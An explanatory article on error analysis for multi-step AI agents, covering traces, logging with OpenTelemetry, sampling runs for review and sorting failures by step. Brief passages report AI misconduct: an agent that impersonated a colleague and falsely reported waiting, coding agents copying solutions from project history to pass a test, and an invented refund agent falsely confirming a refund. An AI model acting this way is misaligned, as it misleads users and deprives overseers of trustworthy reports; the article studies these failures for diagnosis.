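# Error analysis for AI agents: recording, sorting and fixing failures across steps

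## What error analysis of an AI agent is and why it is said to set teams apart

Error analysis means reading the records of an AI agent's work to find where and how it went wrong, then sorting and counting the failures so that a team can decide what to fix. An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling software tools such as a database search or a payment service and responding to what they return. Agent developers adopted error analysis from older fields. In October 2025, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng argued that skill at error analysis and testing best predicts who builds agents well.

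### A refund agent and its failures

A hypothetical support agent handles refunds for an online shop in five steps: it identifies the customer, finds the order, checks the refund policy, issues the refund, and reports the result to the customer. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, which includes the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the loop that passes each tool's reply back to the model. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together.

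A run is one attempt by the agent at one request, and a step is one model call, tool call or message within it. The trace, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the full step-by-step record of the run. The outcome is the state of the world when the run ends, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

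Suppose the shop's developers choose 100 runs at random and read the traces. They find that 70 runs succeeded and 30 failed. For each failed run, they write down the first failure, which is the earliest step where something observably went wrong.

| Step (invented refund agent) | First failures | Share of the 30 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customer | 0 | 0% |
| Find order | 6 | 20% |
| Check policy | 12 | 40% |
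| Issue refund | 4 | 13% |
| Report result | 8 | 27% |

Developers can't tell from the 70% success rate what to repair. The rate would also be 70% if all 30 failures came from a payment tool that timed out, and developers could then fix them with an afternoon's work on the tool, without changing the prompts. The rate also depends on what the developers check. In the eight runs that first went wrong at the report, the agent handled the money correctly and then told the customer something false. A test that checked only the refunds database would pass those eight runs and put the success rate at 78%.

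Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) measured a similar pattern in *APIFlow-Bench*, which tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks in simulated web services. They object to scoring such work with "a single bit", completed or not. They excluded chains that no model passed, because the instructions may have omitted something the grader checked. Of the 219 remaining failed runs at the full length of 20, 169 (77%) had brought the simulated service into the correct final state and failed only when the agent handed over its answer. Two of the simulated services account for 167 of those 169 runs, so the pattern is less general than it looks. Knowing this also helps a developer, because the trouble lay in particular tasks and an average over all of them would have hidden it.

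The last visible symptom can also mislead. In one run of the invented refund agent, the order search returns two orders and the model wrongly picks the older one. The policy check correctly finds that this order is outside the return period, so the agent politely refuses the refund. A developer who saw only the refusal might rewrite the policy instructions, even though the first failure was in the find order step.

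Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a case from a published trace. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. It never tried to copy the repository, but someone who saw only the outcome, a missing repository and a server that never started, might conclude that the agent is bad at copying repositories.

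Long gaps between a fault and its visible symptom seem to be common. Wang and colleagues had a Claude model read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The fault that caused the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run's length later. In a 50-step run, that would mean a fault around step 9 and a symptom about 33 steps later. Because a model annotated the runs and they came from research collections, other teams may see different percentages, but the gap is large enough that reading only the end of a trace is likely to miss the fault.

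### The arithmetic of long tasks

Agents have more chances to fail as tasks get longer. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and the agent cannot recover from an error, its chance of completing a *t*-step task is *p*^*t*. Under these simplified assumptions, an agent with a 95% chance of success at each step would complete a 20-step task 36% of the time, while one with a 99% chance would complete it 82% of the time.

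In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that an agent with accuracy *p* at each step can complete a task of ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with success rate *s*. At a 50% success rate, this is about 14 steps when *p* is 95% and 69 steps when *p* is 99%. An improvement of four percentage points, which would look minor on a test of single steps, makes the manageable task about five times as long.

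Sinha and colleagues present the two assumptions, constant independent accuracy and no self-correction, as simplifications, and real agents depart from both. An agent that gets an error message from a tool will often correct its request and try again, which raises its success rate above what the formula predicts. Steps are also far from independent. Wan and colleagues measured an average success rate of 94.9% for GPT-5.5 on single tasks, from which the formula predicts about 35% for a chain of 20. The model completed 72.7%. They offer two explanations for the gap but do not separate their effects. A model that handles the early tasks in a given service tends to handle the later ones, and part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the grader did not check every intermediate task and a run could pass with some of them undone.

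Other departures lower the success rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a deliberately easy task, looking up words in a list of numbers and keeping a running sum, and planted errors in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record held, the more new ones the models made. The effect was no weaker in larger models, but it mostly disappeared in models that reason at length before answering. Reasoning models can still do worse on longer tasks, however. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments with two such models and finds that asking for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the first steps, which were also in the shorter version. Longer lists in the prompt seem to have caused much of the drop.

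Researchers still disagree about how the risk of failure changes during a task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of work, measured by the time a human would need. This would give each agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. He later withdrew the idea, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk falls as the agent gets further. Zhao replies that curves of success against task length cannot support that conclusion either, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones.

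An agent's average success rate per step can be a poor guide to how often it completes whole tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time in half of all tasks and 80% of the time in the other half, the average is 89.5%. At that rate, the agent would complete 11% of 20-step tasks, but it actually completes 41%, almost all of them from the easier half. Someone who saw only the averages would think that the agent grew more reliable as it went along, although the success rate per step doesn't rise in either group.

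*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and that seems the right way to use it. If every step carried the same small risk, a developer fixing the agent could do little except make the whole of it slightly better. But if failures gather at a few steps, as Wan and colleagues found and as happens in the refund agent, finding those steps is worthwhile.

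### How often, and then where and why

An eval is a repeatable test that measures how well an agent does on chosen tasks. For a refund agent, Anthropic outlines an eval that checks whether the refund went through, whether the agent verified the customer's identity first, and whether the amount stayed under a limit. Running this eval on a few hundred requests shows how often the agent fails and whether a recent change helped. Error analysis means examining those failures to find the step where each one began and what kind of mistake it was.

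A team has to decide what counts as a failure before it can collect failures, and someone has to read a number of them before the team can trust its count. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After these faults were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. A team that trusted the first score would have tried to improve a model that was mostly right.

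### Ng's claim

Ng made the claim in *Check Out Our Course on How to Build AI Agents!*, a letter published on 8 October 2025 in The Batch, the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI. He named the ability to run "a disciplined process for evals and error analysis" as "the single biggest predictor of whether someone can build effectively". A week later, in *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, he restated it as the best predictor of "how rapidly a team makes progress building an AI agent". The first version concerns a person's ability and the second a team's speed, which an outsider could at least try to measure. In both, Ng treats evals and error analysis together as the predictor and does not say how much error analysis contributes on its own.

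He bases this on teams he has watched. Teams without the skill, he writes, can spend months adjusting prompts and building tools with little improvement, and some reach a level of performance they cannot get past. Teams that follow the agent's actions in its traces can see which part of the work is failing and focus on it rather than guess. He compares error analysis to a musician practising the passages where she stumbles instead of replaying the whole piece.

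The argument is plausible, but it rests on Ng's experience with "many teams on many agents". He does not say how many, or how he judged their discipline or progress, and he provides no data for others to examine. The letter also announces his course on the subject. Even if disciplined error analysis predicts progress, it may not cause it, since a team with the time and patience to read traces may have other strengths that make its agent better.

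The consultant Hamel Husain agrees with Ng. In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (March 2025), he wrote that after helping more than 30 companies, he had found that the successful teams hardly talk about tools and "obsess over measurement and iteration". Agreement between two experienced people is some evidence for the method, but both teach it or advise on it professionally, and neither describes a comparison with similar teams that didn't use it.

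### Where the practice comes from

Error analysis for agents comes most directly from supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a book he circulated in draft in 2018, Ng imagines a team whose cat detector mistakes some dogs for cats. One member wants to spend a month adding software that handles dogs better. Ng advises first looking at 100 misclassified images and counting the dogs, which takes less than two hours. If dogs make up 5% of the errors, the month's work can raise accuracy from 90% to 90.5% at best; if they make up 50%, it could reach 95%. He records the errors in a spreadsheet with a column for each kind, lets one image fall under several, and adds columns as new kinds turn up. By the same reasoning, a perfect policy check would prevent at most 12 of the refund agent's 30 failures. Agents can go wrong in more ways than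 classifiers, as Ng explains in *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*. A program that sorts images into cats and other things can make two kinds of mistake, while an agent that processes invoices can misread the due date, confuse the payer with the biller or call the wrong service. So in *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2* he advises developers to read the result of every step and identify which one most often falls well short of what a human would have produced.

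Software engineers had been classifying defects for much longer. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) describes a scheme developed at IBM in which the classes "collectively point to the part of the process which needs attention". The programmer who fixes a defect assigns it to one of eight types, including function (a missing or wrong capability, which calls for a design change), assignment (a few lines that set a wrong value) and interface. Chillarege and colleagues based the type on the repair just made, rather than asking programmers where in the process they thought the defect had arisen, because the answers would be opinions. They kept the classes few and distinct to reduce classification mistakes. In one pilot they went back over a component with a troubled history and found that function defects had grown to almost half of the total by the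 final test phase. That pattern suggested that the design needed a fresh review, and more intensive testing would have missed the cause. Developers of agents have inherited the idea that the mix of failures can show what is going wrong, but it is harder for them to apply because they usually have to label a failure before anyone has found the repair.

The habit of starting error analysis without categories comes from qualitative social research. In 1967, Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced grounded theory, a method for building explanations out of interviews and observations. *Grounded Theory Research* (Corbin and Strauss, 1990) describes its procedures, including two whose names are now used in the error analysis of agents. In open coding, the researcher compares incidents and gives similar ones a common label; several things that nurses do to soothe patients become "comfort work".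 In axial coding, the researcher relates categories to their subcategories and asks under what conditions comfort work happens and what follows from it. Developers use the terms more loosely, open coding for writing free notes on each trace and axial coding for grouping the notes into named categories. Glaser rejected the version of the method that Strauss and Corbin published as a book in 1990 and, as *Grounded Theory as a General Research Methodology* recounts, answered it in 1992 with a book subtitled *Emergence vs. Forcing*. A developer who sorts traces with a ready-made list of failures runs a similar risk of forcing the notes into existing categories. Corbin and Strauss allowed that a researcher might count events later from careful field notes, but warned that one who simply sits and counts may overlook something that nobody had yet identified. In error analysis, a team with 30 failures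 and one free week needs counts to choose what to fix, but it reads the traces before counting.

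## Recording what the agent did at each step

Details such as the exact text a model received or a payment service's reply are lost within seconds unless the harness records them, so developers have to choose what to record before they know which failures they will be looking for.

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that Hamel Husain wrote from the questions he and the researcher Shreya Shankar met while teaching, sets a broad standard. A trace should hold every message, tool call and retrieved document from the user's request to the final response, and for longer workflows also human approvals and database writes.

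### One failed refund

The invented trace below comes from the refund agent. Each row combines a model call with the tool call it led to. The table omits the top of the record, which gives the agent's version, the model used, the conversation number, and the customer's message, in which she says her kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back.

| Step (invented run) | Time | What the agent did | What came back |
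|---|---|---|---|
| Identify customer | 10:02:13 | Called `find_customer` with the login email | Customer C-208, one match |
| Find order | 10:02:15 | Called `find_order` for C-208, "kettle" | Order 5512, £42.00, delivered 8 November |
| Check policy | 10:02:18 | Called `search_policy` with "arrived broken" | Returns policy, version 7: full refund for damaged goods within 30 days |
| Issue refund | 10:02:21 | Called `issue_refund` for order 5512, £42.00 | Status 200, with the text "error: payment not settled, retry after 24 hours" |
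| Report result | 10:02:24 | Told the customer that it had refunded £42.00 to her card | – |
| Outcome check | 10:30:00 | (A separate script searched the refunds database) | No refund for order 5512 |

A reviewer can see from this record that the agent found the right order, applied the right policy and asked for the right amount. The payment service refused the refund, but the agent told the customer it had gone through. The refusal was the first failure, so this run is one of the four in the invented sample that first went wrong at issuing the refund.

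The reviewer also needs the full prompt for the last model call to decide what to fix. If the harness passed on only status 200, the standard web code for a successful request, the refusal never reached the model, and the developers should fix the harness. If the model received the whole error text and still announced a refund, they should look at the instructions or the model.

The last row records the outcome, which developers have to check outside the conversation. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of more than 1,000 professional tasks for agents. Its scoring code checks the files an agent leaves in an output folder against references or criteria that the agent never sees. A shop has no reference answer for a live conversation, but it can query its own database once a refund would have gone through.

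Husain recommends checking a tool call's name, arguments, result and effect separately. In his example, an agent that cancels orders should choose the cancellation tool, pass the right order number, get a successful response and change the order's status before it tells the user anything. A call that passes these checks can still be wrong if the user never approved the cancellation, so the trace also needs to record approvals.

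### Why a search for software errors misses most failures

Keeping only the runs in which a program reported an error might save effort, but it would miss some wrong answers. Imoh (2026) points out in *What Is AI Observability?* that an AI feature can give a wrong answer while every service behind it returns success, and monitoring dashboards will look healthy because the requests completed. In the invented run, a monitor that counts failed requests would count none, because all four tool calls returned success.

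Searching for software errors would miss most of the failures, even if the payment service reported errors properly. If all four failures at the refund step had raised an error, the search would find only those four of the 30 failed runs, or 13%. In the other 26, the agent picked the wrong order, misapplied the policy or misreported the result, using valid requests that got valid replies. The search would also return runs in which the agent met an error, corrected its request and succeeded.

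### Joining the steps into one record

Monitoring software usually stores each operation as a span, a record with a name, a start and end time, and details such as which tool ran. Each span includes the ID of its trace and, except for the top span, the ID of its parent, the span that started it. OpenTelemetry is the open-source project behind a widely used format for these records. Its walkthrough *Inside the LLM Call* shows the typical structure for an agent, in which a top `invoke_agent` span covers the run, with a `chat` span beneath it for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The refund run would have nine spans below the top one, five for model calls and four for tool calls.

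Timestamps can't replace the parent links. If two agents search for orders at the same moment, their spans overlap, and without the links a reviewer can't tell which agent received which result.

Vendors define "trace" differently, but in many tools a trace covers one request and its reply. A session identifier, which OpenTelemetry calls a conversation ID, links the traces of a longer exchange. If the kettle's owner writes again three days later to ask where her money is, the identifier lets the reviewer see her complaint next to the false confirmation. Otherwise, the first trace appears to end with a satisfied customer, and the second starts with a question about a refund that doesn't exist.

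OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* asks software libraries to fill in the conversation ID when it is readily available. Developers who manage the conversation history themselves may have to add it. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal to the makers of the Drupal web publishing system, describes the problems with using custom labels instead. Drupal's AI software put its own labels on related calls by an agent and its sub-agents, so every tool that displayed the calls had to decode the labels and rebuild the groups. Then a new label appeared that none of the existing tools could read.

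When several agents share a task, Husain recommends giving each user request one identifier and logging every message with that identifier, its source and its place in the sequence. Messages between agents need to be logged as carefully as messages to the customer. If the shop split its agent in two, the first agent might ask the second to refund order 5512 without mentioning that only the kettle's lid was broken. If nobody logged that message, the second agent would seem to have refunded too much on its own initiative.

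Some companies route all their model calls through a gateway, a shared program that can log them in one place. Boyu Wang (2026) writes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway's log is not a complete trace because it misses planning, document searches and tool calls that happen inside the application. Wang was writing for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway and so had little reason to exaggerate this limit.

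Handoffs to people also tend to leave gaps in the record. Husain's rule is to continue the trace until the customer's need is met or the session ends, even after a handoff. He would log why the agent handed over the case, what information it passed along, how long the customer waited, what the employee did, and whether the employee knew enough to help. If the trace stops at the handoff, a reviewer can't tell a sensible referral from one that forced the customer to explain everything again.

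### What the OpenTelemetry conventions leave out by default

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are a shared list of names for the details in spans. If one library stores the model's name as `model` and another as `llm_name`, a search using either name misses the runs recorded with the other. Agreed names also let a team change its monitoring tool without rewriting the code that records the agent.

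The names in OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing. The project moved the conventions into their own repository in June 2026, and Boyu Wang found no official release there on 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran (2026) reported in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that everything in the repository still had the status "Development". Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in each of the five versions from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that older libraries should keep producing their old fields unless a developer opts in to the new ones, so two libraries in the same agent may record different fields. Groves (2026) found in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that some libraries that nominally follow the conventions use wrong names or data types. A search for the correct name then skips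 their spans without warning, so he recommends inspecting what a library actually produces.

The optional fields are a bigger problem for error analysis than the unstable names. Each field has a requirement level, and an opt-in field stays empty until a developer turns it on. The levels below come from the conventions for agents and from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as of April 2026.

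| Part of the record | Level | What a reviewer of the invented refund agent can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and messages sent to the model | Opt-in | Whether the model ignored the refusal or never received it |
| Model's replies | Opt-in | What the agent told the customer |
| Tool arguments | Opt-in | Whether the agent asked to refund the wrong order or amount |
| Tool results | Opt-in | Whether the agent contradicted the payment service or repeated its mistake |
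| Retrieved documents | Opt-in | Whether the agent misread the policy or found the wrong one |
| Error type | Required after an error | Whether the payment service timed out or rejected the request |
| Model that answered | Recommended | Whether the failures began when the provider changed models |
| Agent version | Required when available | Whether the failures began with a new prompt or tool |
| Conversation ID | Required when available | Whether the customer came back to complain |
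| Start and end times | In every span | Whether a slow reply led the agent to request the refund twice |

With the default settings, the shop would learn that its agent called `issue_refund` at 10:02:21 and how long the call took, but not which order the agent tried to refund, that the service refused the request, or what the agent told the customer. Engineers can tolerate such gaps in ordinary software. According to the monitoring company OpenObserve, fixing a slow database query rarely requires reading the data in the rows, but fixing a bad model response usually requires reading the prompt and the reply.

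Some gaps remain even after a developer turns on the optional fields. OpenTelemetry defines the tool result as what a successful call returned, so a failed call may leave only a category such as `timeout` or `500`. The advice to retry after 24 hours would then be recorded only in the messages sent with the next model call. For retrieved documents, the recommended minimum is an identifier and a relevance score. If the shop later edits its returns policy under the same identifier, a reviewer will read different text from what the model received. An agent version number is useful only if the team updates it with every change to a prompt or tool.

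The conventions include a standard way to attach a verdict to a trace, but Boyu Wang stresses that a separate program has to produce the verdict. The shop would still have to write its own check of the refunds database.

Fields can also mislead when they are filled in. OpenAI's count of input tokens, the units of text a model reads, includes text the provider had cached from earlier calls, while Anthropic's main count excludes it. Holloran raises this as a problem for cost reports, but it also affects error analysis. A reviewer who suspects that an overlong prompt confused the model could see a low count that omits cached text and wrongly drop the idea. OpenTelemetry recommends recording a model call and its automatic retries as one span, which gives the correct waiting time. When a tool moves money, developers should also log each attempt, because a retry after a lost reply can refund the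 customer twice.

Recording all this is getting easier. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added trace export to its Claude developer platform in October 2026. Adapting a new agent framework still takes "substantial engineering time", according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing it.

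### Making a run replayable

To find out whether a different prompt would have made the invented refund run succeed, a developer has to run part of it again. Rerunning part of a run also helps to establish what caused a failure. But by the next day the payment will have settled, so a repeated request would go through and the developer would not see the failure. Repeating the request against the live payment service would also send real money.

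One solution is to save the tool results and replay them. When the agent calls `issue_refund` for order 5512, the harness returns the stored refusal without contacting the payment service. This is safe and takes few resources, but it works only while the agent makes the same calls as before. If the new prompt leads the agent to look up the payment's status first, the harness has no stored reply to return.

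The alternative is to restore the environment the agent ran in. Sun and colleagues start every task by putting a virtual machine, a simulated computer, into a fixed state, so the agent gets a realistic response whatever it does. The shop could do something similar with a test copy of its database if it had saved the order and payment records as they stood at 10:02. It would also need the original date, because a 30-day return period may have passed by the time of the replay.

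Neither approach reproduces the model exactly. Some providers let developers set a seed, a number that controls the model's random choices, but according to OpenTelemetry this only makes the same result "more likely". A single successful replay may be luck, so several replays are safer.

For conversations, Husain suggests a simpler method he calls "N-1 testing". The developer gives the agent all but the last turn of a real conversation and looks at what it does next. He finds that this often works better than having another model play the customer, because the earlier turns are real, though it is less flexible. The method requires the full text of those turns, which the default settings discard.

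### Long traces and storage

An agent that works for hours can produce a trace too long to read from start to finish. Many monitoring tools show its messages as raw data, which OpenTelemetry acknowledges is difficult to read. Husain recommends a display that shows the conversation first and hides tool results until the reviewer opens them. For a long document such as a contract, a tool can extract the relevant clauses and link each one to its original page, but an expert should check that it extracts the right ones.

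Long runs also make it harder to know what information the model had. When the history grows too long, many harnesses replace its older parts with a summary. A reviewer who reads every earlier step then has more information than the model had after that point. If the summary left out the customer's request for a refund to a different card, the harness caused the omission. The reviewer can confirm this only by reading the prompt as it was sent, including the summary.

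Saving every prompt in full takes a lot of storage, because each model call usually repeats the history so far. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, the prompts together contain *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. For 50 steps of 1,000 tokens, that is 1.275 million tokens, about 25 times the 50,000 in the history itself. A harness can avoid most of the repetition by saving each message once and keeping, for every model call, an ordered list of the messages it contained. If the harness summarizes earlier messages, it can save the summary as another message.

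Teams also save money by discarding the records of some runs. OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend recording a few details, such as the model's name, at the start of a span so that software can decide then whether to keep the trace. At that point nobody knows whether the run will fail. A team that keeps one run in ten this way will lose about nine-tenths of its failures, and it will have no trace to examine if someone complains about a discarded run. If the team waits for the outcome check, it can keep every failure it detects and a random sample of the other runs, but it has to store all the data until then.

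### Sensitive data

The most useful parts of a trace are often the most private. The refund agent's prompts contain names, email addresses and complaints, and Holloran suspects that a company's monitoring vendor controls access less strictly than the company's own database does. For similar reasons, OpenTelemetry doesn't record message content by default. Teams that want to record it can store messages directly in the spans, which suits testing before release, or keep them in separate storage with stricter access and put only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data or high volumes. In April 2026, a common format for these references was still on the project's to-do list, so teams had to invent their own.

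Another option is to remove sensitive details before anyone stores them. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes doing this in the collector, a program that receives traces from the application and forwards them to the monitoring tool. Husain warns that redaction software misses some sensitive details, so somebody has to check its output. He also warns that edits must preserve the behaviour under study. In the earlier invented run, where the agent chose the older of two orders, replacing both order numbers with the word "order" would hide the mistake. Replacing them with "order A" and "order B" throughout the trace would protect the customer and leave the mistake visible. Similarly, shifting all dates by the same number of days conceals when the customer bought something but still lets a reviewer work out whether the return period had passed.

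Husain ranks redacted traces third. He would first look for real conversations that the team may read, such as those of test users or customers who agree to share them, and then for experts who already have permission to see the data. He ranks invented conversations last because they give only limited evidence of how real customers will behave.

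## Choosing runs to read and noting what went wrong

Suppose the shop's agent handles 5,000 refund requests a month. The developers have a complete trace of every run but only have time to read about 100 traces. Their choice of runs affects which failures they can find and whether they can tell how common those failures are.

### What a random sample can show

The simplest method is to give every run the same chance of selection. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of all runs, a random run does not contain it with probability 1 − *p*, and none of *n* random runs contains it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

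| Share of runs with the failure | Chance of seeing it in 30 runs | In 100 runs | In 299 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Common failures turn up quickly, but a failure in 1% of runs has only a 63% chance of appearing in 100 traces. The developers would have to read 299 traces to raise that chance to 95%. At the shop, that failure would affect about 50 customers a month. A single case is also easy to dismiss as a fluke, and the chance of seeing at least two in 100 traces is 26%.

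A random sample also gives an estimate of the overall failure rate. In the invented sample, 30 of 100 runs failed. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 22% to 40%, using the Wilson method. For an observed share *q* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96, the ends of this interval are:

(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If the developers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. If they read four times as many runs, 400, and found the same share of failures, the interval would be roughly half as wide, from about 26% to 35%.

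The counts for single steps are less reliable. In the invented sample, 12 runs first failed at the policy check and 8 at the final report. If the two kinds of failure were equally common, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time.

### Looking where failures are likely

Developers can find more failures per hour by reading runs that look suspicious. *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) lists five methods for choosing runs, from the most exploratory to the most targeted. The table applies them to the refund agent.

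| Method | Use at the invented shop | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw 100 of the month's 5,000 runs | Rare failures |
| Clustering | Group similar runs and read a few from each group | Failures that the grouping software doesn't separate from normal runs |
| Extreme values | Read the longest runs and those with the most tool calls | Failures in ordinary-looking runs, such as a quick but wrong refusal |
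| Classifier | Read runs that a program or model flags as likely failures | Kinds of failure that nobody built it to find |
| User complaints | Read runs that customers complained about | Failures that customers don't notice or don't report |

Complaints are easy to collect, but in ordinary chatbot use they leave out most failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a Claude model label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 62,557 as failures of some kind. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was visible in 12% and mixed in the other 9%.

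Failures were often invisible partly because most of the conversations contained a single user message, so the user had no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible dropped to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

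People waiting for money probably complain more than people chatting with a bot, but not about every error. The customer in the broken-kettle example will write again if her refund doesn't arrive, but probably not if she receives it twice. Developers who read only complaints would therefore learn about missing refunds and overlook double ones.

Unusually long runs are another obvious place to look. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) compared three ways of picking 100 runs from one pool, in which agents handled airline and retail requests from simulated customers. One sample was random, one contained only conversations with at least ten customer messages, and one was picked by simple rules that flagged behavior such as a customer rephrasing a request or an agent repeating the same tool call. Three experts judged whether each run gave a developer at least one plausible idea for improving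 the agent, without knowing which method had picked it.

| Sample of 100 runs | Failed runs | Useful to a developer | Useful among successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 54% | 41% |
| Long conversations | 70% | 74% | 50% |
| Simple rules | 52% | 82% | 67% |

The overall difference between using the rules and choosing long conversations could be due to chance. Much of the advantage of choosing long conversations came from the larger share of failures among them. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for this, that method's lead over random selection shrank from 20 percentage points to about 9, while the rules kept most of their lead. But the rules can't detect when the agent states something false, such as the wrong return period, in a conversation that goes smoothly. The customers were also simulated, and real ones may show frustration differently.

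Classifiers have a similar weakness. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that copies results from clinical trial reports into tables and uses disagreement between its agents to flag entries for human review. The flagged entries made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them corrected far more mistakes than reviewing the same number of entries at random, but missed the other 60%.

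Clustering can uncover problems that nobody thought to look for, although the results depend heavily on the method. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) searched three collections of coding agents' actions for cheating, such as copying a solution from a project's history. With random selection, a reviewer would read an average of 6, 91 and 29 actions before reaching the first confirmed case. A standard clustering method took 4, 20 and 87. It did worse than random selection in the third collection, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to tune it. Their own tool, which highlights actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others, took 1, 4 and 3.

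The shop could use such a tool to compare runs from before and after a change to the agent. The tool would be less useful for finding a failure that was equally common in both sets, and a failure that occurred in only one or two runs might not form a visible cluster.

Husain and Shankar recommend keeping some random runs in every batch, because these may contain failures that none of the current signals detect. The random runs also let the developers estimate how many failures the signals miss. If complaints and flags pick out only 12 of the 30 failures in the invented random sample, they probably miss more than half of the failures in all 5,000 runs.

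### Why a targeted sample can't give a failure rate

In the pool Chen and colleagues studied, 37% of randomly chosen runs failed, compared with 70% of long conversations. A team that estimated its failure rate from long conversations alone would get nearly twice the real figure, and reading more of them would not correct the error.

The team can correct for the selection if it knows the size of each group and chooses runs at random within it. Suppose the invented shop has 500 long conversations and 4,500 short ones in another month, and the developers read 50 of each. They find 25 failures among the long conversations and 5 among the short ones, or 30 in 100. But each long conversation they read represents 10 runs, and each short one represents 90. The estimated number of failures is therefore 25 × 10 + 5 × 90 = 700, or 14% of all runs. This estimate is less certain than you might expect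 from 100 readings, because each failure found among the short conversations adds 90 to the total.

*CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of software agents that also operate graphical interfaces, used this kind of weighting. Reviewers read 214 of 2,040 attempts, choosing up to two failures and one success for each combination of model, subject area and test condition. The study then weighted each attempt by the size of its group divided by the number read from that group. *Harness-Bench* (2026) sampled 80 runs from each pairing of model and harness. It stored each run's record with its probability of selection, which is needed to correct the rates later.

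Failure rates from a sample weighted towards unusual traces need correcting before they can describe normal use, which is easy to forget. Langfuse's *Error Analysis for LLM Applications*, a tutorial from a company that sells monitoring software, recommends choosing about 100 varied traces and deliberately including many unusual ones. Its example is a chatbot that gives parents phone support in the manner of their own child. The sample includes all 11 of the chatbot's multi-turn sessions, which make up 11% of the sampled traces but only about 2% of all sessions. The tutorial then calculates "failure rates", the highest of which is 58% for impersonating the real child. Langfuse labels the results illustrative because they come from only 19 traces. Labelling all 100 would make the rates steadier, but they would still describe the selected traces rather than the chatbot's normal work.

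### Why successful runs need reading too

In Chen and colleagues' random sample, 41% of the 63 successful runs showed something a developer could improve. Some agents had broken a policy or wasted tool calls but still succeeded. Suppose the invented refund agent skips the policy check and refunds a customer who happens to qualify. The run passes the outcome check, but the agent could later refund a customer who doesn't qualify. *AgentLens* (2026) uses the term "lucky pass" for this problem in coding agents, whose solutions can pass every test despite a flawed process.

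A run can also pass when it shouldn't. Zhong and colleagues found that agents taking a coding test called Commit0 could use the project's history to look up the code they had to rewrite. After the test's maintainers blocked this, one model's score dropped from 50.0% to 18.8%. Someone who read only failed runs would have missed the problem, because the copied solutions passed.

Successful runs also provide a comparison. If the refund agent searches the policy twice in most failed runs, a developer might suspect that the repeated search causes the failures. They have much less reason to suspect it if the agent searches twice just as often when it succeeds.

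### Inventing tasks when real runs are scarce

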